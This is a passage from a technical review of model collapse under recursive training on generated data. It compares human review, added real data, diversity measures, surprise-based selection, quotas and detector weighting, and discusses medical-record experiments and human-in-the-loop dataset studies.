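| Gillman and colleagues, human movement | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ferbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

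None of these experiments used human reviewers, so "review" here includes automatic selection and correction. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering to future work. The experiment on human movement shows that correction helped when real data was present, and the CIFAR-10 runs show that adding real data to curated outputs helped. Neither experiment shows both whether review could have preserved coverage without real data and what review added when real data was present.

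Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two, but trained for only one round. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on 50 billion tokens, varying the proportion of human text to synthetic text from another language model. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

| Human share of training data | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24.3 |
| 75% | 25.9 |
| 50% | 27.6 |
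| 25% | 30.7 |
| 0% | 46.1 |

Making a quarter of the data human-written closed about 70% of the gap between training on purely synthetic text and training on purely human text. In a related experiment with another small model, researchers used a program to select the synthetic texts whose word patterns best matched human writing. Models trained on the selected texts did about as well as models trained on unselected ones. This suggests that adding human text helped far more than selecting synthetic text. But a person might notice faults that a comparison of word patterns would miss, and the synthetic text may not have had many obvious faults to remove.

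The theory gives another reason to doubt that review is what preserves coverage. Without curation, a model that already matches the real data continues to match it when trained on a mixture of real data and its own outputs, apart from sampling and training errors. When people choose their favourite outputs, their choices introduce a distortion, which the real data limits. Correctness checks or careful edits could instead reduce distortion by removing errors that would otherwise build up.

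To settle this, the comparison has to keep the total amount of data and the number of rounds the same in all four versions. It has to measure both the share of known rare content and the quality of individual outputs. If rare content survives equally well in both versions with real data, the review isn't what preserves it.

Suppose a cook can spend an hour either checking 20 generated recipes or writing down one family recipe that isn't in the collection. A fifth version would skip the review and spend all of the cook's time on writing. This version would be the most useful to anyone with a limited budget.

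## Selecting for the whole collection instead of item by item

To write down missing recipes, a cook first has to find out which ones are missing. That requires measuring the whole collection, and a curator can use the same measurements to decide which outputs to keep.

### A higher average without the pickles

Suppose a model generates 1,000 recipes in the same proportions as real recipes: 900 soups, 90 breads and 10 pickles. Reviewers rate each recipe out of ten. Half of the soups get 8 and half get 6. Sixty breads get 8 and 30 get 6. The pickles are usable but a little odd, and all get 5. The developer keeps only the recipes that got 8, which leaves 450 soups, 60 breads and no pickles.

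| Measure | 1,000 generated recipes | 510 kept recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Vendi score | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| Vendi score of order ½ | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| Average rating × Vendi score | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Pickle recipes | 10 | 0 |

Three of the five measures improve, including one that is supposed to measure diversity.

### What each measure misses

The most direct approach is to count known rare categories, but this only works for categories someone has listed, and small counts are unreliable. If 1 in 1,000 real recipes is for pickles, a developer who generates 10,000 recipes should expect ten pickle recipes. A model that has kept the right share would still produce five or fewer about 7% of the time, so a count of five is weak evidence of a loss. With 100,000 recipes, a count of 50 instead of the expected 100 would be clear evidence of one.

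A category's content can also change without the category shrinking. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators for six rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and accessories, and disturbed some of the generated data between rounds. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share of the real data. Other images had drifted across the classifier's boundary and replaced them in the count.

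Developers can also measure perplexity on human text that they held back from training. This tests the model rather than the collection, but a model that has lost some content should predict text about it poorly. Perplexity is an average, so it can improve even when the model gets much worse on a small part of the text. Suppose 1% of the held-back text is about pickles. If perplexity on that part rises from 20 to 200 while perplexity on the rest falls from 20 to 19, the overall figure improves to about 19.5. Scoring the pickle text separately would reveal the loss, but developers would have to think of doing that.

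*ForTIFAI* adds that perplexity mainly reflects fluency, so it can fail to show that a model has lost facts. Its alternative test uses a passage from the training text and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to a true continuation than to a false one. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates how many completely different items a collection is equivalent to. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) sets out the calculation:

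1. Build a matrix of the similarity between every pair of items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical.
2. Divide the matrix by the number of items. Its eigenvalues λ_i then add up to 1, so they behave like shares of a total.
3. Calculate the entropy of these shares, −Σ λ_i ln λ_i, and exponentiate it.

Two identical recipes score 1, two with nothing in common score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

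For simplicity, the recipe example treats recipes of the same kind as identical and different kinds as having nothing in common, so the eigenvalues are the shares of each kind. The score rises slightly when the pickles disappear because the more even split between soups and breads adds a little more entropy than losing the pickles removes.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) addresses this weakness with unbalanced collections by adding a parameter q, called the order. The score becomes (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q)), which approaches the ordinary score as q approaches 1. Lower values of q give more weight to rare items. At q = ½ the score falls from 1.82 to 1.64, so the loss is visible. But if q is too low, every small difference between two soups counts as diversity, which can hide the loss of a whole kind.

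A higher Vendi score isn't necessarily better, either. A collection split equally among the three kinds would score 3, about twice the real figure, and 1,000 unrelated strings of nonsense could score close to 1,000. A developer therefore has to compare the score with a real sample's. Simpler diversity measures have the same problem. When Drayson and colleagues trained GPT-2 for nine rounds on its own unrestricted samples, its score for varied wording rose from 95 to 99.8, compared with 89 for human text, while its score for similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7 out of 100.

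Reporting quality and coverage separately is safer, as precision and recall do for images. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) combines the two, which may suit a search for varied and promising experiments. For training data, a gain in quality can hide a loss of coverage in a combined score, as it does in the recipe example when the average rating is multiplied by the Vendi score.

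### Screening a corpus before training

Measurements over a whole collection can also help a developer judge whether data from elsewhere contains generated text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a corpus on three features:

- the variety of its vocabulary
- how steeply the frequencies of its word sequences fall off towards the rarest ones
- how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each document, since models tend to disagree less about generated text.

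The overall score is the distance between these features and those of a reference sample written before generative AI was widespread, adjusted for each feature's normal variation and for overlap between features. The score ranked corpora by how contaminated they were, even in tests on held-out families of generators.

Some human text, such as contracts and program code, is naturally repetitive and can cause false alarms. Vocabulary measures can also be misleading for clinical notes. A simple threshold flagged clean corpora four times as often as intended. Myakala and colleagues brought the false alarm rate close to the intended level by stabilising the calculation and setting the threshold on a second set of clean text.

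The benefit to a developer of acting on the score is less clear. In a small training test, contamination didn't reduce accuracy, so there was no damage for pruning to repair. Pruning more than the generated share of a corpus also risks deleting good human text. The score measures how unusual a corpus is overall, so it wouldn't reveal that one rare subject is missing.

### Training on what the model finds surprising

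Recursive training pushes models towards text they already rate as likely. Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, try to counteract this by training on the text that the current model predicts worst. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The current model continues 1,000 fixed prompts. Each prompt is the first 64 tokens of a human text, and the finished text is up to 128 tokens long.
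2. The new texts join a pool that contains 15,000 human texts and everything generated in earlier rounds.
3. The current model calculates the perplexity of every text in the pool.
4. The developers train the next model on the 1,000 texts with the highest perplexity.

The ranking doesn't require knowing which texts people wrote. It also changes from round to round, because a model that has just trained on one kind of text assigns that kind a higher probability.

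The researchers ran ten rounds with Llama2-7B on Wikipedia articles, BBC news and abstracts of language-technology papers. When they trained only on the latest generated texts, the diversity of words within each output fell by about 7.5%, and accuracy at choosing a sensible ending for a sentence fell by about 23% in relative terms. By the fifth round, the model responded to a prompt about a Bulgarian church with little except "The church is a" repeated.

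Selecting the most surprising texts prevented this. Word diversity stayed about as high as when the researchers trained on randomly chosen human texts, and accuracy was slightly higher. The model also put nearly all its probability on a few next tokens less often than under any other method they tried. Results were similar for three other language models.

However, nearly all the selected texts were human-written, so the method worked largely by finding human text in the pool. Human texts made up about 94% of the pool in the first round and still about 60% after ten. Gambetta and colleagues compared their method with random human texts, random generated texts and the texts with the most varied wording, but not with a random draw from the same mixed pool. Such a draw would also have been mostly human, so it is uncertain how much the perplexity ranking added.

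A second experiment gives better evidence that surprise itself matters. The researchers sorted 10,000 human texts by perplexity, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate copy of the original model on each group. They did the same with 10,000 generated texts. Within both sets, models trained on more surprising texts made less concentrated predictions. Generated texts still did more harm than human ones.

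Neither experiment measured whether particular rare subjects survived. The selection also distorts the proportions of different kinds of text. Wikipedia supplied fewer than 100 of the 1,000 texts in each round because the model already predicted Wikipedia text well. One Wikipedia passage, about the US Bill of Rights, had a perplexity of 1.6, compared with 44.5 for an abstract about a word database. A developer who wants realistic data would have to put some of the predictable text back.

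### Ignoring what the model already predicts

*ForTIFAI*, which appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, applies a similar idea to individual tokens. Its method trains the model only on less predictable tokens, ignoring any to which the model already gives a probability above 90%. At each stage of the main experiment, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and a batch of new human text was added. By the sixth stage, only about a sixth of the data was untouched human writing.

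The paper reports that models trained with the new method tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing, though its conclusion gives 1.7. The 2.3 figure comes from one batch of text that the models rewrote at every stage. A model counted as failing when it scored below 75% on the test of true and false continuations, which happened between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training and after about three with the new method. The final scores differed less. After five rounds on Wikipedia text, a small Llama model scored 71.4% on retained facts with the new method and 69.2% without it.

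Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested the method independently in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions. Ordinary training left the model's confidence 4.9 percentage points too high relative to its accuracy, after they corrected for its initial overconfidence. Training that ignored predictable tokens left it 1.9 points too low. Accuracy stayed at about 57% in both cases, so the results support the claim about confidence but don't show that the method preserves knowledge.

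Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend selecting in the opposite direction. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* analyses models that keep the outputs they are most confident in. When Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of the answers, the model became overconfident faster than when they kept a random half. They ran this test only once and used a simpler selection rule, so their result doesn't refute the proof. But it suggests that a method can prevent collapse in one sense and still narrow a model's outputs.

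Some of the narrowing may be avoidable without selection. In the same study, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds of ordinary training. It stayed flat in a single run where the researchers trained on each answer once instead of twice and stopped cutting off unlikely tokens.

### Rare or wrong?

Unusual but valid text and errors both have high perplexity, so discarding surprising outputs loses much of the tail, while favouring them lets in noise. Gambetta and colleagues found little nonsense among the texts they selected, but their generation settings excluded most unlikely tokens. In the GPT-2 experiment with unrestricted sampling, selecting the most surprising outputs would probably have favoured incoherent text.

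Gambetta and colleagues suggest an upper limit on perplexity to exclude random text, but the limit could also exclude the most unusual human writing. It doesn't filter out plausible inventions either. One of the surprising generated texts they present as informative describes a BBC series called *The Dyson Enigma*, and the text's perplexity can't show whether the series exists.

Human review could help here, because people can often tell a rare but sound text from a faulty one. Suppose a model generates 10,000 texts, of which 9,500 are ordinary and sound, 100 are rare and sound, and 400 are faulty. A perplexity threshold flags 80 of the rare texts, 320 of the faulty ones and 190 of the ordinary ones. Reviewers read only these 590 texts, about 6% of the total, and catch all 320 faulty ones.

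| What happens to the 590 surprising texts | Rare sound texts left | Faulty texts left |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps them all | 100 | 400 |
| The developer discards them all | 20 | 80 |
| Reviewers reject only the faulty ones | 100 | 80 |
| Reviewers also reject 60% of the rare ones | 52 | 80 |

This is a much better use of reviewers' time than reading texts at random. Humans in the Loop similarly recommends sending low-confidence items to people. But how much this improves coverage depends on reviewers accepting texts that look strange. In the last row, review removes most of the faults but also nearly half of the rare texts. A developer could require reviewers to name a specific fault before rejecting a text, and send texts on unfamiliar subjects to a specialist.

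Fluent falsehoods are harder to catch because they often have low perplexity, so few of them would reach the reviewers. Gambetta and colleagues did not test perplexity combined with human review, so the idea is promising but unproven.

### Quotas

A quota fixes how many items of each kind a collection must contain. This is a simple way to approximate the acceptance rule that would restore real proportions, and it can do so while lowering average quality only slightly. In the recipe example, suppose the developer keeps the best half of each kind instead of every recipe rated 8. The collection then contains 450 soups, 45 breads and five pickles, which matches the real proportions exactly, and its average rating is 7.97 instead of 8.

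Quotas are harder to set for recipes than for the ten digits that Yi and colleagues balanced. Setting a quota for every combination of 20 cuisines, 20 main ingredients and 20 cooking methods would create 8,000 categories, far too many for a collection of 1,000 recipes. Broader categories don't protect the variety within them, so five nearly identical recipes for pickled cucumbers would satisfy a quota. Comparing the Vendi score within each category with the score for real recipes in the same category could reveal this repetition.

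If the model rarely produces pickle recipes, it may be cheaper to ask a cook for ten than to generate enough recipes to fill the quota.

### Favouring text that people probably wrote

The weighted sampling that Drayson and colleagues tested controls the mixture by origin instead of subject. They trained their detector on human text from ten fields and on the output of 27 language models. It was right about 95% of the time on similar text and 86% of the time on new fields and a model it hadn't seen. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote a text, the text's weight is proportional to

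(1 − q)^b.

With b = 1, a text with a 10% probability of being generated is nine times as likely to enter the next training set as one with a 90% probability. Larger values of b strengthen this preference, which compensates for the detector's tendency to label too much text as generated. The researchers drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained and used no text more than ten times.

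The experiments covered two small models, each with two ways of generating text, and used pools in which between a third and a half of the text was human-written. Compared with training on the whole pool, the method lowered the final models' perplexity on real text in all 12 cases, by 26% in one and by 1.5% to 7.4% in the others. SmolLM2's outputs also became 6% to 20% more varied, but with one way of generating text, their similarity to human writing fell by more than 10% in two of the three pools.

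This is good evidence that weighting by origin can limit the damage from generated text. But if the detector misclassifies text in an unusual dialect as machine-generated, the weighting will make that dialect rarer.

### Forecasting which rare content will disappear

Developers could act sooner if they knew which rare content was at risk. Running many rounds of training would show them, but it takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues, who found the disappearing bags, instead forecast the result of six rounds from separate trainings of one round each.

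Their forecast has two parts. The first part is the chance of each possible number of rare examples in a training set, which they calculate with simple probability. Suppose each set has 64 fresh real images, 5% of them rare on average, and 64 images from a model that now produces the rare kind only 2% of the time. The chance that the next set contains no rare images at all is 0.95^64 × 0.98^64, or about 1%. The second part is how a model responds to a given number of rare examples. The researchers can't calculate this, so they measure it by training many models on sets with different numbers of rare examples. They then combine the two parts, round by round, to estimate the risk that the typical core of the rare kind falls below half its real share.

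In tests on simple two-dimensional data, forecasts of this risk were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of model. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth because the model's response changed from round to round, a problem that a separate check detected. On Fashion-MNIST images, the method tracked how the risk changed when the generated data was disturbed, with an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 points for a simpler method.

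This could help a developer decide how much fresh real data to add before the loss happens. But the training sets had only 128 examples, and the researchers had to specify the rare kind of content and its real share in advance, so the method can estimate the risk only to kinds they already know about.

### What curators have to know beforehand

All these methods depend on a reference sample of real data or on prior knowledge of which rare categories exist. Counts, quotas and forecasts need a list of categories, and realistic quotas also need each category's true share. Held-back perplexity and corpus screening need real text, and so does judging whether a Vendi score is too low. The detector needs examples of human and generated writing. In the main experiment on selecting surprising text, the pool supplied thousands of human texts, although the method seems to need none of these inputs.

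Qiao and colleagues found that a reference sample can do harm if it covers only part of the real data. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, can indicate how incomplete a sample is. If 50 of the 1,000 real recipes in a sample are each the only one of their kind, the estimate implies that about 5% of further real recipes will belong to kinds missing from the sample.

The estimate doesn't identify those kinds, but people with different backgrounds can name some of them without reading any generated recipes. A cook who has used acorn flour, for example, can add it to the list in a few seconds.

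## A test on medical records and images

Doctors can name many of the rare findings that a collection of medical records should contain, so a missing one is easier to notice there than in a collection of recipes. The loss also matters more, because a model that no longer mentions fractures may fail to report one. The medical study by He and colleagues examined more than 800,000 synthetic reports, notes and images to see how recursive training affects such findings. The researchers blame the damage on the lack of mandatory human verification. Their conclusion would be stronger if one of their experiments had shown that such verification prevents the damage.

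### The training loops

The researchers ran the same procedure on several kinds of data:

- 216,307 chest X-ray reports and 790 general clinical notes, using GPT-2
- 9,464 sets of instructions for patients leaving hospital, using a larger version of GPT-2
- 1,000 records of glaucoma patients at a Beijing hospital, using Qwen3-8B, a newer and much larger language model
- 9,781 chest X-rays with their reports, using R2GenGPT, a system that writes a report from an image
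- 5,534 chest X-rays without reports, using an image generator.

In each case, the first model trained on real data and generated a synthetic dataset. The next model trained only on that dataset and generated another, and this continued for four rounds. Every new model started from the same pretrained weights instead of its predecessor's, so damage could pass from one round to the next only through the data.

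This is a severe test because no authentic text was added after the start and nobody reviewed the generated text before it went into training. The generation settings also favoured likely words. The language models ran at temperatures of 0.7 or 0.8 with unlikely tokens cut off, and R2GenGPT used beam search. Rare content would probably have lasted longer under plain sampling.

### What disappeared from the text

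The table shows the loss in each round for the general clinical notes. Its first row describes the authentic notes and the model trained on them.

| Notes | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on authentic notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 18,970 | 656 | 17.5 |
| Round 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 80.7 |
| Round 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 213.6 |
| Round 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440.5 |
| Round 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 786.6 |

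In the first round, the notes lost 29% of their medical terms but only 4% of their distinct words, so a developer who counted distinct words would have seen little change. Part of that first drop may be due to a smaller sample, since the paper's ratios of distinct words to total words imply about 450,000 words of authentic notes but only 260,000 in the first synthetic round. After the first round, the amount of text grew slightly, but the number of medical terms still fell by more than half.

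The X-ray reports lost even more variety. Their vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of the reports in the last round followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the researchers' sample, but pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained. The main text places this loss in the X-ray reports, but a figure caption places it in the discharge instructions.

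GPT-2 wrote these reports without an image or patient to describe, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had little reason to object when a report didn't mention a fracture.

The eye-clinic records lost medical detail even though their vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456 words. This growth would score very well on a simple measure of diversity, but the new words were largely irrelevant to medicine. Terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, and by the last round the records had largely lost the distinctions that doctors use to choose a treatment.

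The results were similar for discharge instructions, which each model wrote starting from the patient's diagnoses and medications. Useful instructions, such as when to take a drug or return for a check-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words. The total number of medical terms more than tripled because the texts had become so long. The overlap between the patient information a model received and the text it wrote fell by 99%.

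### False reassurance

In the R2GenGPT loop, every model received the real X-rays, and only the reports were synthetic. The real images didn't keep the reports varied. The share of distinct reports fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% after four rounds, when the whole collection used only 94 different words. Each report had to be between 80 and 120 tokens long, which must have contributed to the uniformity, but this limit was the same in every round.

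The researchers counted a report as false reassurance if it described no acute findings when the patient had a critical one. The false reassurance rate rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. They describe the second figure as four in ten reports, so the rate among patients with a critical finding was presumably higher. The average detection rate for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%.

Some of the other figures for this experiment conflict:

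- **The safety score.** This score is the average of the detection rate, the share of reports free of invented content and a measure of usefulness. The text reports a fall of 70%, but a figure caption gives a fall from 0.843 to 0.381, which is 55%. The smaller fall must be right. With 8% detection and about 80% of reports free of invented content, the score could not have dropped below about 0.29, a fall of 65%, even if the reports had been completely useless.
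- **Collapsed lungs.** Detection falls from 82% to 30% in one passage and rises from 34.2% to 95.2% in another. An average of 8% over five findings is compatible with 30% but hardly with 95.2%, which would bring the average to 19% on its own. The higher figure may include reports that mention a collapsed lung only to rule it out.
- **Normal reports.** The share of reports describing a normal chest starts at either 60% or 40.1%. Both accounts put it at about 95% in the last round.

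None of these conflicts changes the direction of the result, since detection clearly got much worse.

This experiment provides the study's best argument for human verification. The loss of rare content shows up here as errors in individual items, which reviewers are good at catching. For example, a radiologist who compares a report with its X-ray can see that the report has missed a collapsed lung.

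The mix of cases in the verified data depends heavily on whether the radiologist rejects faulty reports or corrects them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 X-rays show a critical finding and the system detects 8% of them. If the radiologist rejects every report that misses a finding, 32 abnormal cases remain alongside up to 600 normal ones. Every remaining report is correct, but abnormal cases have fallen from 40% of the collection to 5%. If the radiologist corrects the reports instead, all 400 abnormal cases stay. A rule that requires verification would therefore also need to require correction, or the verified data could be even less representative than the original X-rays.

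### Fewer women, fewer young patients

The image generator's output also drifted. FID, which measures distance from the real images, rose from 22.9 in the first round to 115.9 in the fourth. Pneumonia became rarer in the images, while enlarged hearts stayed common. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, and the range of ages narrowed towards about 60.

The researchers also tested whether synthetic images could replace real ones in training a diagnostic program. A program trained on 5,000 synthetic X-rays did worse on most conditions than one trained on 5,000 real ones, and the gap was largest for lung lesions. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently help.

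A radiologist checking images one at a time would not have stopped the drift in sex and age, because a sharp X-ray of a 60-year-old man contains no error to reject.

### What the physicians' edits measured

Four successive models each wrote discharge summaries for the same 25 patients. Two physicians independently edited the 100 summaries without knowing which model had written each one. They corrected errors and restored missing information until each summary was acceptable for clinical use.

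| Model | Text changed by the physicians | Model's text that survived |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Second | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| Third and fourth | 87.6% | Under 22% |

The two columns can add up to more than 100% because the first also counts text the physicians added. Their measurements agreed reasonably well.

The first model was trained on authentic summaries, so 56.8% is the amount of editing needed before any recursive training. Recursive training added about 31 percentage points to that already high figure. GPT-2 is also old and weak by current standards, and a modern system would probably start from a much lower figure.

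No model seems to have been trained on the physicians' edited summaries. The methods section describes training each later model on the previous model's synthetic outputs, and it mentions the physicians' versions only as a way to measure quality. The experiment therefore measures how much work it takes to repair the summaries, not whether training on the repaired summaries would have prevented the collapse.

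The researchers draw a different conclusion. They write that the common assumption that human review will filter out poor content "fails in practice", because a hurried doctor can miss fluent but unsafe text. This may well be true, but their physicians had instructions to fix whatever was wrong, and they changed most of the text rather than hurriedly giving routine approval. If anything, this suggests that careful doctors do notice the damage.

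He and colleagues expect informal review to fail but recommend a formal requirement that a clinician approve each document. Their study tested neither, because every training loop ran without human review.

Training on the physicians' versions would probably have helped. A summary in which a doctor has changed nearly 88% of the text is largely human-written, and the doctor will have put back details about a real patient. But a good result would be hard to credit to review, since training on summaries that doctors wrote from scratch might work equally well.

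### The remedies that were tested

For text, He and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 5,000 X-ray reports per round for four rounds. They tested three remedies: mixing in real reports, increasing the number of synthetic reports each round, and combining real reports with automated filtering. None of these remedies involved people reviewing the data.

| Training data in each round | Distinct words after four rounds | Perplexity on authentic reports |
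|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 62 | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 84 | 346.6 |
| 25% real, chosen at random | 43 | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 93 | 8.1 |

Including real data greatly limited the rise in perplexity. The starting model's perplexity was about 5.4, based on the increases the paper reports. It rose to 211.5 in a run with only synthetic data, but to 8.2 with 25% real data, 6.8 with 50% and 6.2 with 75%. Using more synthetic data didn't help and may have increased perplexity further, but the difference between the two synthetic-only runs is uncertain because the figure of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209.

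The results are much worse when measured by word count, with both filtering and random mixing losing nearly all of the vocabulary. The researchers emphasise that filtering kept more than twice as many words as random mixing, 93 against 43. But the paper gives the starting vocabulary as 6,025 words in one place and 3,611 in another. Even on the smaller figure, filtering kept 2.6% of the vocabulary and random mixing kept 1.2%. The abstract's claim that filtering with real data "effectively preserves diversity" is therefore misleading. Random mixing also left fewer words than using no real data at all.

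The model predicted authentic reports fairly well but used only 43 words when generating its own. One likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts authentic text, including text about unusual patients. The generated reports all began from the same one-word prompt, and the settings favoured likely words at every step. The model may have retained much more than its outputs showed, in which case better sampling would have recovered some of it.

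The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the real reports that were least like the others. Choosing synthetic reports this way probably favours typical text, so the extra words may have come mainly from the unusual human reports, but the researchers didn't test the two selections separately.

Results for the images were also mixed. With 25% real data, filtering improved FID by 40%, bringing it close to the result for 50% real data without filtering. Using half real images restored the balance between men and women almost exactly. But the error in the age distribution fell only from 10.3 years to 7.6 even when three-quarters of the images were real. At that share, at most a quarter of the previous round's age error can carry over, so most of the remaining error must have arisen in the last round. The image generator may have reproduced age poorly, or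 the age estimates may have been unreliable because synthetic patients have no birth dates, and adding real data can't fix either problem.

### Three reviewers and four rounds

No published medical experiment seems to have retrained a model over several rounds on data that people reviewed. Other medical warnings rely on argument. For example, *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a 2026 viewpoint article in *JMIR Medical Informatics*, extrapolates from research on model collapse to hospital records and presents the result as a theoretical framework.

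Outside medicine, one experiment comes close to what is needed, although it was meant to build a dataset, not to study collapse. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, wanted to collect hateful statements paired with calm, factual replies. They first trained GPT-2 on 880 pairs from experts at two campaigning organisations. The model generated new pairs, and three trained reviewers approved, edited or discarded each one until they had about 500. The researchers then retrained GPT-2 from scratch on all the pairs collected so far, and repeated the process for four rounds.

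They later ran four additional rounds in parallel, each starting from the data collected by the end of the fourth round. In these, they steered the model towards particular target groups, and in most they also added outside material. The last column of the table shows the range of results for these additional rounds.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 4 | Steered rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs accepted unchanged | 1.5% | 10.9% | 3.3–6.4% |
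| Pairs accepted after editing | 35.8% | 50.1% | 53.1–66.2% |
| Editing effort per accepted pair | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.31–0.37 |
| Repetition | 3.8 | 8.0 | 5.5–6.0 |
| Novelty compared with earlier data | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73–0.76 |
| Imbalance between target groups | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.1–3.1 |

Over the first four rounds, the reviewers accepted more of the model's outputs and had less to correct, so individual outputs were improving by their standard. Meanwhile, the collection became more repetitive and less balanced. Pairs about Muslims grew to more than half of the fourth round's data, while those about Jews, migrants and disabled people dwindled. The reviewers noticed that the pairs they could accept without changes tended to be short and somewhat stereotyped, such as variations on "you cannot say this about an entire religion".

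This is the best available evidence about repeated human review, and it weighs against the claim that review protects coverage. The collection narrowed even though the conditions were quite favourable. The reviewers had two weeks of training, read every pair, and could rewrite pairs as well as reject them. The experts' original pairs also stayed in the training data and still made up 35% of it in the fourth round.

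However, the experiment had no version without reviewers, so it can't show how much they reduced the narrowing. The reviewers were also told to make only minimal edits, which limited how much new material they could add. The words they added made up about 10% of the words in the accepted pairs in the first round and 3% by the fourth. Reviewers with more freedom might have kept the collection more varied.

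The steered rounds reversed much of the damage with the same kind of review, so the improvement came from changing what the model generated. In the version that only told the model which group to write about, imbalance fell to 3.1. In the three versions that used outside material, it fell to about 2.1, slightly below the 2.2 of the experts' original pairs. With steering, reviewers could accept fewer pairs unchanged and had to edit more, which suggests that a high acceptance rate is a poor sign of a healthy collection.

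### Other experiments with people

A few more studies have real people curate a model's data, but they stop before the second round of training or don't train a model at all.

Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning with HED-IT*, had two people edit Italian dialogues and trained models on the edited and unedited versions. The edited dialogues were less repetitive, and the models trained on them performed better, especially the smaller ones. An annotator could edit 39 dialogues an hour, compared with 17 when writing them from scratch. This is good evidence that human editing improves data for a single round of training.

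In the same study, some dialogues were excerpts from film scripts written by people, and others came entirely from ChatGPT. The editors deleted 56% of the film excerpts but only 2% of the generated dialogues, which reduced the film excerpts' share of the collection from 27% to 15%. The editors had good reasons, since many excerpts made no sense without the film. But generated dialogues are nearly always clear and self-contained, so a rule that favours clarity will tend to favour generated text over human text.

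Two studies looked at how human involvement affects the variety of stories. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o repeatedly chose a story from their neighbours in a network and developed it further. Over 25 iterations, variety declined slightly in AI-only networks and rose in mixed networks, which ended with the most varied stories. Human-only networks were the least varied overall, because people tended to stay close to the original story. People also rewrote the stories they chose, so the result doesn't show that choosing alone would have had the same effect.

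Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided story writing into planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. The stories were much more alike when AI filled every role than when people did. The researchers then gave one role to people and left the rest to AI. Stories became much more varied when people did the planning or revising than when they did the writing or reviewing. Independent raters found the stories less creative when people revised them, but not when people planned them, and the variety from human planning lasted through all the later AI stages.
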